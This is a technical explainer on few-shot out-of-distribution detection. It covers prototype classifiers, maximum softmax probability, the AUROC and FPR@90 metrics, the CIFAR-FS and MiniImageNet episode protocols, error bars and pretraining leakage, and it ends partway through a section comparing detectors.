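# Out-of-distribution detection with only a few in-distribution examples per class

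## The task: learn a few classes from a handful of examples and reject everything else

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that belong to none of the classes a model should recognise, which are called its in-distribution (ID) classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2021 survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The classifier should reject these images, but without an OOD detector it will label each selfie as a dish. Selfies violate the assumption behind most classifiers that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, which the survey calls the closed-world assumption.

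Most research on OOD detection assumes plenty of labelled ID data. In few-shot OOD detection, the model gets only a few labelled examples of each ID class, usually one to ten, and must still classify new inputs from those classes and reject the rest.

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-Domain Detection for Low-Resource Text Classification Tasks*, describe how customers of IBM's Watson Assistant build a chatbot by listing the intents it should handle, such as booking an appointment or ending a meeting, and giving sample utterances for each. An intent may have fewer than 20 samples, because labelling by domain experts is expensive. Users can type anything, and 29% of the test utterances in Tan and colleagues' conversation data matched no intent on the bot's list. Kvinge, Howland and colleagues (2021), in *One Representation to Rule Them All*, point to science and medicine, where identifying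 every class in a dataset would take an expert too long, so some classes never get a labelled example.

### A score, then a threshold

An OOD detector usually has two parts. A scoring function turns the input x into a number s(x), and a threshold τ turns that number into a decision. If a high score means that x looks like a known class, the detector accepts x when s(x) is at least τ and rejects it otherwise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, uses the opposite convention, in which a high score means OOD. The two conventions are equivalent, but the difference causes trouble with one of the metrics below.

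A classifier needs this extra machinery because its output usually has no entry for "none of these". The last step is usually a softmax, which takes one raw number per class (a logit), exponentiates each, and divides by the total. The results are positive and add up to 1, so they can be read as class probabilities. For any input, even one that belongs to none of the known classes, all of the probability is divided among those classes, and the classifier picks the one with the largest share.

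The largest softmax probability is often high even when the input is nonsense, because the exponential grows fast and turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. On average, it assigned its predicted digit a probability of 91%.

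The same paper nevertheless proposed using that number as a detector. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest class probability the classifier outputs, used here as the ID score. It can work even when all the scores are high, because detection depends on how inputs score relative to each other. The noise images scored 91% on average, but in about 90% of random pairs of a real digit and a noise image, the digit scored higher. MSP needs no retraining and no computation beyond the classifier's normal output, and it has since been the baseline for more elaborate detectors.

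In this literature, "out of distribution" mostly refers to an input's class, not its image quality. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution for any model with a dog class, so the detector should accept it and the classifier should label it a dog.

### One episode, from support set to answer

Few-shot classification developed separately, to deal with a shortage of labels. Its standard unit is the N-way K-shot episode, a small self-contained task with N classes and K labelled examples of each. Suppose an ecologist wants a camera in a wood to recognise foxes, badgers, hares, roe deer and pine martens, and has five labelled photographs of each. That is a 5-way 5-shot episode. The 25 labelled photographs form the support set, and the new photographs the model must classify form the query set.

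Twenty-five photographs are too few to train a deep network from scratch. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) warns that even retraining an existing network on so few examples would overfit badly. Developers therefore first train the model on base classes, which are other categories with hundreds of labelled images each. The base classes deliberately exclude the ecologist's five animals, which are called novel classes. The part of the model that carries over to the novel classes is the feature extractor f, the network that turns an image into a vector of numbers.

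The classifier that Snell and colleagues put on top of it is about as simple as a classifier can be. For each class n, average the feature vectors of its K support examples. The result is the class's prototype:

cₙ = (1/K) · Σ f(x), summing over the K support examples of class n.

A query goes to the class with the nearest prototype. To get probabilities, apply a softmax to the negative squared distances:

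p(n | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − cₙ‖²) / Σₘ exp(−‖f(x) − cₘ‖²), where m runs over all N classes.

Suppose a photograph lies at squared distance 1 from the badger prototype and at 4, 5, 6 and 7 from the other four. The exponentials of the negative distances are 0.368, 0.018, 0.007, 0.002 and 0.001, which sum to 0.396, so "badger" gets a probability of 93%. With one shot per class, the prototype is the single example. Adding a sixth animal takes five more photographs and one more average, with no retraining.

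The hard part is learning the feature extractor f, which must place images so that the average of five examples from a class represents that class. Snell and colleagues train f on simulated versions of the test task. At each training step they draw some base classes at random, pick a few examples of each as the support set, and pick further examples of the same classes as queries. They compute the prototypes, classify the queries, and take −log p(n | x) as the loss for each query x with true class n. Gradient descent then changes f so that queries land nearer their own prototype relative to the others. Because each step draws classes afresh, memorising any one set gains little, and training favours features that suit classes in general.

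This is meta-training, in which the model trains on many episodes drawn from the base classes so that it learns to adapt to new ones. It helps to make the training episodes harder than the test by including more classes. For 5-way tests on MiniImageNet, a standard set of small photographs, Snell and colleagues trained on 20-way episodes for tests with five examples per class and on 30-way episodes for tests with one. They reached 68% accuracy with five examples and 49% with one, where guessing gives 20%. Later feature extractors do better, but the gap between one example and five gives an idea of how much each extra label improves accuracy.

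Every query in those tests belonged to one of the five classes. If a wild boar walks past the ecologist's camera, the prototype classifier will label it a fox, a badger, a hare, a deer or a marten, and it can do so with high confidence. Suppose each squared distance in the example grows by 20, to 21, 24, 25, 26 and 27. Every exponential in the formula shrinks by the same factor, which cancels between numerator and denominator, so "badger" still gets 93%. The image has moved a long way from all five prototypes in a direction that increases each squared distance equally, and a feature space with hundreds of dimensions has many such directions.

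Snell and colleagues use the same cancellation to show that their method amounts to a linear classifier. Expanding −‖f(x) − cₙ‖² gives −‖f(x)‖² + 2cₙ·f(x) − ‖cₙ‖², and the first term is the same for every class, so it drops out of the softmax. The probabilities therefore depend on how much nearer the input is to one prototype than to the others, not on how near it is to any of them. An unknown input gets a low maximum probability only when it sits roughly between prototypes. With five classes, the maximum reaches its lowest possible value, 20%, when the input is equally far from all five prototypes. Only experiments can show whether real unknown images tend to fall between prototypes or off to one side, where MSP can't detect them.

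### Classify or reject, with both kinds of class new

*HyperMix* (Mehta, Liang and colleagues, 2023) combines few-shot classification with OOD detection. The only ID data is a support set of K labelled examples from each of N classes. Each query comes either from one of these classes or from some OOD distribution, and the model must return either one of the N classes or "OOD".

Any few-shot classifier can attempt this task once it has a score s(x) and a threshold τ. With MSP, s(x) is the largest of the probabilities p(n | x) over all N classes. If s(x) is below τ, the answer is "OOD"; otherwise, it is the class with the largest probability. A model can be good at distinguishing badgers from foxes but poor at detecting that a boar is neither. Mehta and colleagues measure these two abilities separately, using classification accuracy on the ID queries alone and a detection metric on the ID and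 OOD queries together.

The few-shot task also differs from ordinary OOD detection in when the ID classes become known, which matters as much as the smaller amount of data. In the ordinary setting, developers know the ID classes before training. When Zhang and colleagues benchmark detectors on CIFAR-10, for example, the classifier trains on 50,000 images of ten classes, or 5,000 per class, so the whole network can learn features suited to those ten. Only the OOD inputs are unknown in advance. In the few-shot task, as Mehta and colleagues stress, meta-training happens without knowledge of either the ID or the OOD classes, so the feature extractor is complete before the ID classes are known.

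A class's status can also change. Wild boar are OOD for the ecologist now, but they become ID if five labelled photographs of boar are added to the support set. Kvinge and colleagues make this point about their own version of the task, where a small support set defines what counts as unknown and the definition can change with every episode. A detector therefore can't rely on a fixed idea of what unknown inputs look like, and has to judge each query against the support set it has been given.

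The two halves of the task also conflict. A few-shot classifier has to generalise broadly enough to recognise a badger seen from behind in the snow when all five examples show badgers from the front in summer, but that same breadth leads it to accept the boar it should reject. Mehta and colleagues describe few-shot learning and OOD detection as each making the other's main difficulties worse, and that seems right. A classifier could learn how far the badger class extends from 5,000 photographs, but mostly can't from five.

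### Near and far unknowns, and two ways to keep score

Mehta and colleagues call out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs near-OOD if they come from other classes of the same dataset, and far-OOD if they come from a different dataset. They test on near-OOD inputs, which are harder to reject. For example, a photograph of a boar is harder to reject than one of a house number.

The wider literature separates near-OOD from far-OOD data differently. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put two other datasets of everyday objects in the near group, and digits, textures and scenes in the far group. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied to divide cleanly by meaning, so there they grouped the datasets by how difficult they were for detectors. Near-OOD figures from their benchmark and from few-shot papers therefore come from different tests.

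Two metrics recur in the few-shot results. Take an invented episode with ten ID queries and five OOD queries, scored so that higher means more ID-like:

| Queries | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.41 |
| OOD | 0.90, 0.70, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The 10 ID and 5 OOD queries here form 50 pairs. Three ID queries score higher than the OOD query at 0.90, seven score higher than the one at 0.70, nine score higher than each of those at 0.55 and 0.45, and all ten score higher than the one at 0.35. The ID query therefore scores higher in 38 of the 50 pairs, an AUROC of 76%. Uninformative scores would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

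FPR@90 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at a single threshold τ, set so that it accepts 90% of the ID inputs. Lower values are better. Here, setting τ = 0.58 accepts nine of the ten ID queries. Two of the five OOD queries score above this threshold, at 0.90 and 0.70, so FPR@90 is 40%.

AUROC and FPR@90 can change by very different amounts. If the ID query at 0.58 drops to 0.50 and nothing else changes, AUROC falls only from 76% to 74%. FPR@90 rises from 40% to 60%, because τ has to fall to 0.50 to keep nine ID queries, and the OOD query at 0.55 is then accepted too. FPR@90 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID inputs, which in a few-shot task are likely to be the ones that look least like the support examples.

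Comparing FPR@95 across papers also takes some care, because it depends on which class counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. On the original scores in the table, catching at least 95% of five OOD queries means catching all five, including the one at 0.90, and therefore rejecting seven of the ten ID queries. The same scores that gave an FPR@95 of 40% now give 70%. AUROC avoids this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, it stays the same if you swap the positive class and reverse the sign of the scores.

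AUROC needs no threshold, and FPR@90 sets one afterward from the scores of the test inputs, so researchers can compute both metrics without choosing a threshold in advance. But someone running a chatbot on 20 utterances per intent has to choose the threshold τ beforehand.

### One task under several names

Tan and colleagues called their version of the task "zero-shot OOD detection and few-shot ID classification", where "zero" is the number of OOD examples available for training. Two papers from the next year gave much the same task other names. *OOD-MAML*, by Jeong and Kim, called it few-shot out-of-distribution detection and defined OOD samples as samples from classes unseen in training. *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning*, by Liu, Kang and colleagues (2020), added queries from classes absent from the support set to an N-way K-shot episode and called the task few-shot open-set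 recognition.

Open-set recognition is an older field that also requires a model to classify known classes and detect unknown ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that, for classification, it tackles the same problem as OOD detection, and that much of the difference is a matter of convention. Open-set benchmarks split one dataset into known and unknown classes, while OOD benchmarks bring in a second dataset. Open-set work also discourages extra training data, and OOD detection covers a broader range of learning tasks. Liu and colleagues saw a larger difference. In their account, an OOD example can be a doctored image of a known class rather than an example of a new one, and OOD examples are often easier to detect than unseen classes from the same dataset.

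By that standard, the near-OOD test of Mehta and colleagues is an open-set test, although it is labeled OOD, because its unknown inputs are unseen classes from the same dataset. *One-Class Meta-Learning* (2021) likewise uses "out-of-distribution detection" for a step in few-shot open-set classification. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), Miyai, Yang and colleagues survey work built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and judge that the boundary between open-set recognition and OOD detection has effectively disappeared.

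Kvinge and colleagues argue for a separate term, out-of-support detection. Their example is a dataset of dog photographs in which the support set covers Newfoundlands and pugs. A Labrador is out of support because no labelled example shares its class, yet it comes from the same distribution of dog photographs. Standard OOD tests use much more obvious outliers, such as digits or noise mixed in among photographs. Kvinge and colleagues are right that these tasks differ and that success at detecting obvious outliers guarantees little about detecting subtle ones. But this is the distinction between far-OOD and near-OOD, and their task has the same form as that of Mehta and colleagues, with a support set, queries and a "none of the above" answer. Results under any of these names are relevant to one another as long as the unknown inputs come from a comparable source.

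"Few-shot" can also describe a task with no episodes and no split into base and novel classes. *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Easwaran and Genest, 2025) defines K-shot OOD detection as training on K labelled images from each ID class and then testing on the complete test set. The ID classes are fixed and known from the start, only the training images are scarce, and a pretrained CLIP model supplies the features that meta-training would otherwise have to produce.

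The term "few-shot OOD detection" is more misleading when the scarce examples are outliers, meaning sample OOD inputs that a model may learn from during training. *FROB* (Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris, 2021) uses the term this way, and its model has the full ID training data. "Few" can also mean hundreds in this setting. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, a version of the method without self-generated outliers fell to chance on one test set once the supply of real outliers dropped to about 800. The ecologist's problem has 25 labelled images altogether and no outliers. Fang and colleagues nonetheless cite Dionelis and colleagues alongside Mehta and colleagues in a single list of few-shot methods.

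## How CIFAR-FS and MiniImageNet are used to test rejection

Two small image datasets, CIFAR-FS and MiniImageNet, are the source of most results on the version of the task where the known classes arrive only with the support set. Both began as tests of few-shot classification, where every query belongs to a known class. Researchers adapted them to test rejection by adding queries from classes outside the support set.

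### Two datasets of 100 classes

CIFAR-FS and MiniImageNet each have 100 classes, with 600 images per class. MiniImageNet is a small subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and its images are 84×84 pixels. *Toward Better Generalization in Few-Shot Learning through the Meta-Component Combination* (2025) describes MiniImageNet's classes as a random selection from ILSVRC-2012, the 1,000-class edition of ImageNet. The paper that introduced the dataset used 80 classes for training, according to acolyer's 2017 blog post *Matching networks for one shot learning*. Papers now use a later split of 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing, which Liu and colleagues credit to Ravi and Larochelle.

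*Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* (Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues, 2018) introduced CIFAR-FS, which rearranges CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images and 100 test images of every class, so a classifier sees all the classes during training. CIFAR-FS pools the 600 images of each class and splits the classes instead, again with 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. Its images are 32×32, with about a seventh as many pixels as MiniImageNet's.

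Developers train the feature extractor on the 64 base classes, choose settings on the 16 validation classes, and report results on the 20 test classes, which serve as the novel classes. Mehta and colleagues tuned every detector with adjustable settings by grid search on the validation classes. Because these classes come from the same dataset as the test classes, the tuning gives more help than the ecologist would get if the unknowns in the wood were of some other kind.

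MiniImageNet's classes are a random selection, so a novel class can closely resemble some of the base classes. For example, a feature extractor trained on several dog breeds has already learned features that help it recognize a new breed. Two other datasets avoid this by splitting along broader categories. In tieredImageNet, which has 608 ImageNet classes in 34 categories, no category appears in both training and test. FC100 uses the same CIFAR-100 images as CIFAR-FS but keeps each group of related classes in a single split.

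Splitting classes by category should also make rejection harder, because the test classes then come from fewer categories. In tieredImageNet, the 160 test classes come from eight categories. If those categories were equally large, nearly half of the unknown queries in a 5-way episode would share a category with a known class.

### One test episode, step by step

Mehta and colleagues test a detector as follows:

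1. Draw 5 of the 20 test classes at random. These are the ID classes for this episode.
2. Draw 5 labelled images of each class (10 in the ten-shot version) and give them to the model as its support set.
3. Draw 10 more images from the same five classes as ID queries, and 10 images from the other 15 test classes as OOD queries.
4. Have the model classify and score all 20 queries. Compute classification accuracy on the ID queries, and AUROC and FPR@90 on the full set.
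5. Repeat for 400 episodes and average the results.

Over many episodes, each test class is ID about a quarter of the time and in the OOD pool the rest of the time, so a detector that treats the same kinds of input as unknown in every episode can't score well.

Each episode has only twenty queries, ten ID and ten OOD. These form 100 ID-OOD pairs, so a single episode's AUROC moves in steps of one percentage point, or half a point if two scores tie. The share of ID queries accepted moves in steps of ten points, so "accept 90%" means accepting nine out of ten. FPR@95, the usual metric in ordinary OOD detection, would require accepting all ten. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, recommends also reporting the error rate at 99% acceptance but warns that this is meaningful only with a large evaluation set.

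The small number of ID queries can also make FPR@90 look better than it should. Suppose each episode has its own threshold, set at the second-lowest of its ten ID scores so that nine queries pass. If we add a new ID image from the same classes, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the eleven ranks, and the detector rejects it if it falls in the bottom two. The threshold therefore accepts only 9/11 (82%) of new ID images on average, and a threshold that accepts fewer ID images usually accepts fewer OOD images too. Setting one threshold on the pooled ID queries of all 400 episodes would largely remove this effect and would probably give a worse FPR@90. Mehta and colleagues' description of the protocol fits either calculation.

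A single episode's AUROC is also noisy. If ID and OOD scores follow two bell curves of equal width and the true AUROC is 78%, the AUROC measured from ten ID and ten OOD queries has a standard deviation of about 10 points. Averaging 400 episodes narrows the 95% confidence interval for the mean to about ±1 point, ignoring differences in difficulty between episodes.

### Why results from different papers don't line up

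Other papers use the same datasets with different rules. To test their method, PEELER, Liu and colleagues draw ten test classes per episode and treat five as known and five as unknown. In their OOD-MAML experiments, Jeong and Kim use 25 ID and 25 OOD queries and fix the rejection threshold before testing.

| Protocol | Examples per known class | Test episodes | Network | Measure of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
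| Mehta and colleagues | 5 or 10 | 400 | ResNet-12 | AUROC and FPR@90 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1 or 5 | 600 | ResNet-18 | AUROC |
| Jeong and Kim | 5 | 1,000 | Small network with 4 or 5 convolutional blocks | Share of OOD queries rejected, and accuracy of the accept/reject decision, at a preset threshold |

Some of these differences probably matter little. Liu and colleagues varied the number of unknown classes per episode from one to ten and, separately, the number of unknown queries per class. AUROC barely changed in either case. Drawing unknowns from 5 classes rather than 15 is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between two papers' results.

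The number of known classes matters much more. When Liu and colleagues went from 5 known classes to 10, with one example of each, their method's classification accuracy fell from 58% to 42%, as expected with more classes to confuse, but its AUROC rose from 62% to 75%. They conclude that tasks with more varied classes are more robust to unknown inputs. Whether or not they are right, changing only the number of classes moved AUROC by 13 points, which is more than most gaps between competing methods.

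The network and the scoring rule also affect results for what is nominally the same baseline. In *Hyperbolic Dual Feature Augmentation for Open-Environment*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also test on MiniImageNet with five known and five unknown classes. For a prototypical network with five examples per class, they list an AUROC of 60%, compared with 66% for Liu and colleagues' version, but a higher classification accuracy, at 80% compared with 74%. Yu and colleagues use a ResNet-12 and score queries by the entropy of the class probabilities, while Liu and colleagues use a ResNet-18 and the largest probability.

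Jeong and Kim's results are the hardest to compare with the rest. They choose a threshold that accepts 95% (or 98%) of ID inputs on 1,000 tasks built from the base classes, then apply it to novel classes, where it may accept a different percentage.

You can check whether it does from two figures in their results. Detection accuracy is the share of all 50 queries that the detector correctly accepts or rejects. With 25 of each kind, it is the average of the share of ID queries accepted and the share of OOD queries rejected, so doubling it and subtracting the OOD rejection rate gives the ID acceptance rate. For the 95% threshold and the version of the method with three synthetic outliers:

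- On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, 2 × 97.1 − 99.2 = 95%.
- On CIFAR-FS, 2 × 67.5 − 54.9 = 80%.
- On MiniImageNet, 2 × 62.1 − 67.7 = 56%.

The threshold carried over almost perfectly to new characters, but on MiniImageNet the detector apparently rejected nearly half the images it should have accepted. Its OOD rejection rate looks better there than on CIFAR-FS mainly because it rejected more images of both kinds. The same calculation gives acceptance rates above 100% for some of the competing detectors on Omniglot. Those pairs of figures can't come from a single threshold, so that paper's comparison between methods needs some caution.

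### What the error bars cover

Few-shot papers usually give a ± margin with each result. The standard calculation gives a 95% interval of ±1.96σ/√T, where σ is the standard deviation of accuracy (or AUROC) across T episodes. The formula assumes that the episodes are independent samples from a wider population of images, but they all come from the same 12,000 test images. A five-shot episode in the protocol of Mehta and colleagues uses 45 images, so 400 episodes make 18,000 draws from those 12,000, and the ten-shot version makes 28,000.

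Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oops, I Sampled it Again* that such a confidence interval describes how results would vary if you drew new episodes from the same images, not if you collected new images. You could shrink the interval almost to nothing by running a million episodes, without adding any images to the dataset.

Lafargue and colleagues measured the effect of reusing images by computing confidence intervals for few-shot classification on nine datasets in two ways. They first drew 600 episodes in the usual way, allowing images to recur, and then drew episodes without reusing any image until the dataset ran out. On a set of 840 texture photographs, one classifier's interval grew from ±0.5 to ±4.5 points. The best guides to CIFAR-FS and MiniImageNet are probably Omniglot and a collection of fungi, whose test splits of 13,180 and 13,463 images are close in size to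 their 12,000. The intervals roughly doubled on both, from ±0.49 to ±0.89 on Omniglot and from ±0.88 to ±1.89 on the fungi. They shrank on the largest datasets, because 600 episodes used only a fraction of the images.

These intervals are for accuracy, not AUROC, and doubling may still understate the uncertainty when the test has only 20 classes. Episodes that share no images can still share classes. Two random 5-way episodes have 1.25 ID classes in common on average, and at most four episodes can have no ID classes in common. If the 20 test classes are unusually easy to tell apart, drawing more episodes won't reveal it. Liu and colleagues averaged over five random divisions into known and unknown classes on CIFAR-10, but kept the standard split on MiniImageNet, as nearly everyone does.

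The episode formula also misses variation from training, so an interval of half a point around one trained model does not include it. Two runs of the same method can produce different feature extractors, and different training recipes certainly can. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in how their developers trained them, to isolate the effect of training on OOD detection. *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (2026) gives some idea of the scale in a different few-shot setting. Over several repeats of a one-shot experiment, its method's error rate at 95% acceptance had a standard deviation of up to 2.8 points on a single test set.

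Mehta and colleagues also don't define the ± in their results, and some rows have values about twice as large as others. Even the smaller values don't fit the protocol. With 400 episodes and 10 ID queries in each, accuracy is computed from 4,000 answers. For an accuracy of 78.9%, one standard error is then √(0.789 × 0.211 / 4,000), or 0.65 points, and a 95% interval is about ±1.3 points, but the table lists ±0.45. Either the experiments used more queries than the description suggests, or the ± measures something narrower than a 95% interval.

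A one-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another, even where the printed intervals don't overlap. The large gaps in their table, some of which exceed ten points, are not in doubt.

Lafargue and colleagues recommend a fairly easy improvement: running both methods on the same episodes and analysing the difference in each. Hard episodes tend to be hard for every method, so much of the noise cancels. Across 135 comparisons with no reused images, 57 were conclusive with ordinary confidence intervals and 94 with paired tests. In one case, the paired test reversed a result that was significant under the usual procedure. Pairing would suit few-shot OOD detection especially well, since researchers often apply several detectors to one trained model and can easily give them all the same queries.

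### What the episodes leave out

Mehta and colleagues' episodes contain no far-OOD inputs. Most detectors usually reject such inputs more easily than near-OOD ones, but MSP with a prototype classifier may not, because it can be just as confident far from every prototype. We therefore can't tell from these episodes whether a detector that does fairly well on unfamiliar animals would still accept an image of static.

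They also contain no deliberately damaged images of known classes, though the ecologist's camera will produce images of badgers in fog and badgers blurred by motion. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) includes this kind of test for models trained on plentiful data. In addition to near-OOD and far-OOD sets, it uses ImageNet-C, which has artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, and ImageNet-R, which has drawings and other renditions of familiar classes, and it counts both as ID. This is called full-spectrum OOD detection and is abbreviated FS-OOD, the same abbreviation that Mehta and colleagues use for few-shot OOD detection.

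Mehta and colleagues test one kind of damage to the support set by replacing between 10% and 40% of the labelled examples with images from other classes. This is a sensible test because, with five examples per class, a single wrong label affects a fifth of the examples the model has for that class.

Half the queries in these episodes are OOD, which is far from most real uses. AUROC and FPR@90 don't depend on that share, but the usefulness of a detector does. Take one that accepts 90% of ID inputs and 50% of OOD inputs, which is about the best FPR@90 that Mehta and colleagues report on CIFAR-FS. Out of 1,000 inputs:

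| Share of inputs that are OOD | ID inputs rejected | OOD inputs rejected | Share of rejections that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 50 | 250 | 17% |
| 29%, as in Tan and colleagues' chatbot data | 71 | 145 | 33% |
| 2% | 98 | 10 | 91% |

If only one animal in fifty is a species the ecologist didn't list, nine out of ten rejected photographs will show a listed animal, such as a fox or a badger. Yu and colleagues also use the even split to decide which queries to reject. When they compute the rejection metrics, they treat the 75 highest-scoring queries out of 150 as unknown, but a user in the field wouldn't know how many queries are unknown.

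Accuracy and AUROC, reported separately, also don't measure how often the whole system gives the right answer. A badger counts as a success only if the detector accepts it and the classifier then labels it a badger. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026), which applies the task to video clips, adds a metric that combines the two steps, the open-set classification rate. It is the area under a curve that plots, at each threshold, the share of known queries the model both accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown queries it accepts. If most of the ID queries a detector accepts are misclassified, it scores badly on this metric even if its AUROC is good.

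Finally, five known classes are few compared with the dozens of intents a chatbot may need. A test split of 20 classes is too small to provide dozens of known classes as well as some unknown ones. The higher AUROC that Liu and colleagues found with ten classes is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how well rejection would work with a hundred.

### What papers of 2025 and 2026 use

MiniImageNet is still used for plain few-shot classification. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) tests on 600 MiniImageNet episodes, with training episodes of 20 or 30 classes, much as Snell and colleagues did in 2017. Yu and colleagues use both MiniImageNet and CIFAR-FS for few-shot open-set recognition.

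Most work called "few-shot OOD detection" now uses ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, and a pretrained CLIP model instead of meta-training. *GP-Adapter* (2026), a typical example, uses 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled images per class and takes its OOD inputs from four other datasets: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. Although each class has few examples, the support set contains 1,000 to 16,000 images in total, far more than the ecologist's 25 photographs.

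This protocol fills two of the gaps by including many classes and far-OOD inputs. Its standard version lacks the near-OOD test, but some papers add one. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds a near-OOD experiment to its main results. *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses harder OOD sets from the OpenOOD benchmark and tests ImageNet-10 against ImageNet-20, two small selections of ImageNet classes with similar meanings.

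Papers that vary the number of examples also show why a single setting can mislead. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) trains with 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 images per class. Classification accuracy rises with every step, but far-OOD detection is best at 1 and 16. Comparing only the 1-shot and 4-shot results would suggest that extra labels harm detection, while comparing only the 4-shot and 16-shot results would suggest that they help.

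### When the network has already seen the "novel" classes

The episodic test depends on the novel classes being new to the feature extractor, and pretraining can break this condition unnoticed. A network pretrained on all of ImageNet has already trained on hundreds of labelled photographs of each of the 20 MiniImageNet test classes, quite possibly including the query images. The five support examples then only have to indicate which class is meant among those the network has already learned, which is much easier than learning a new class from five images.

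The leak makes rejection easier because the network has already learned to separate the known classes from one another and from the 15 classes that serve as unknowns. An unknown query may therefore land in a tight cluster well away from the support examples, whereas an object from a class the network never saw in training might not.

CIFAR-FS has a weaker form of the same problem, because its images aren't from ImageNet but many of its categories have counterparts there. Models trained on web images are harder to judge. CLIP learned from a huge number of captioned pictures, which must include most common animals and objects, but outsiders can't check which ones. It can also get information about a class from its name, without any labelled images. *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* (2026) keeps MiniImageNet and tieredImageNet for its main experiments for this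 reason, and describes CLIP's language-derived class representations as a confound.

There is a reasonable case for ignoring the leak. ImageNet has classes for red fox, badger, hare and wild boar, and if a pretrained network recognises the boar as different because it was trained on thousands of boar images, that helps the ecologist, who wants a camera that works. A test that forbids pretraining would underestimate how well the system the ecologist would install works.

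But the result then holds only for classes that the pretraining data covered. It would be a poor guide for someone sorting an undescribed species of beetle, or faults in a newly designed machine part, where labelled examples are most likely to be scarce. Lafargue and colleagues test on other domains by leaving out the ImageNet portion of a larger benchmark, which removes the direct overlap for a network trained on ImageNet. This helps much less for a network trained on the web, where birds, flowers and aircraft are all well represented. To measure how well such a network learns from five examples, researchers would need classes that they can show were missing from its training data.

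## The comparison in which established detectors did not beat maximum softmax probability

Mehta and colleagues ran seven OOD detectors on the episodes described above, using networks trained only on the base classes. They concluded that many recent detectors fail to outperform MSP when labelled examples are scarce, but their figures support a narrower claim. Two detectors did much worse than MSP and another tied with it, while outlier exposure did better than MSP with one type of classifier and worse with another. The test also left out several scores already in common use. Scarcity may not be the main reason for the result, since researchers with more than a thousand images per class have found MSP nearly as hard to beat.

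### MSP, entropy and ODIN

Three of the seven detectors use nothing but the classifier's probabilities. Write zₙ for the logit of class n, which in a prototype classifier is the negative squared distance to cₙ. MSP is the largest of the probabilities p(n | x), while the entropy detector uses all of them:

s(x) = Σₙ p(n | x) · log p(n | x).

This score is Shannon entropy with its sign reversed, so a high score still means "known". It is 0 when one class has all the probability and −1.61 when five classes share it equally. It can differ between two inputs that have the same MSP. If the top class has 60%, the score is higher when one other class has the remaining 40% than when four others have 10% each.

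ODIN, which dates from 2017, adds two adjustments to MSP. It divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax, and it changes each pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log maxₙ p(n | x; T)), and then s(x) = maxₙ p(n | x̃; T).

This nudge is meant to raise the classifier's confidence more for known inputs than for unknown ones. The temperature changes how much the smaller logits count. When T is very large, the top probability is approximately 1/N + (z_max − z̄)/(N·T), where z̄ is the average logit, so ODIN ranks inputs by how far the largest logit is above the average.

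Neither MSP nor the other two formulas depends on the overall distance to the prototypes, as the badger example showed for MSP. For example, a query at squared distances 10, 14, 15, 15 and 16 from the five prototypes and another at 60, 64, 65, 65 and 66 both have an MSP of 0.967. They also have the same entropy and the same lead of the largest logit over the average, so no choice of temperature can separate them. Only ODIN's pixel change could, if it affected the two images differently.

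MSP reflects one useful signal, the length of the feature vector. Suppose a linear classifier without biases gives logits of 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0, so that MSP is 0.967. Halving the length of the feature vector without changing its direction reduces the logits to 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and MSP falls to 0.74. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) cites earlier findings that unknown inputs tend to have shorter feature vectors than known ones. This difference probably helps explain why MSP works as well as it does.

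The main advantage of maximum softmax probability (MSP) in a few-shot task is that it needs no further estimate from the support set once the classifier has its five prototypes. Two other detectors do need one, and 25 images are a poor basis for it. Mahalanobis distance requires an estimate of how the features spread in each direction. pNML, a 2021 detector that estimates how much worse than an ideal learner the classifier could do on an input, requires the inverse of a matrix built from the support features.

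### One trained network, several scores

Mehta and colleagues' feature extractor is a ResNet-12, a fairly small convolutional network that turns each image into 640 numbers. They trained it on the base classes for 200 passes through the data to name each image's class and, at the same time, identify which of four rotations they had applied to it. They then discarded the output layers for both tasks.

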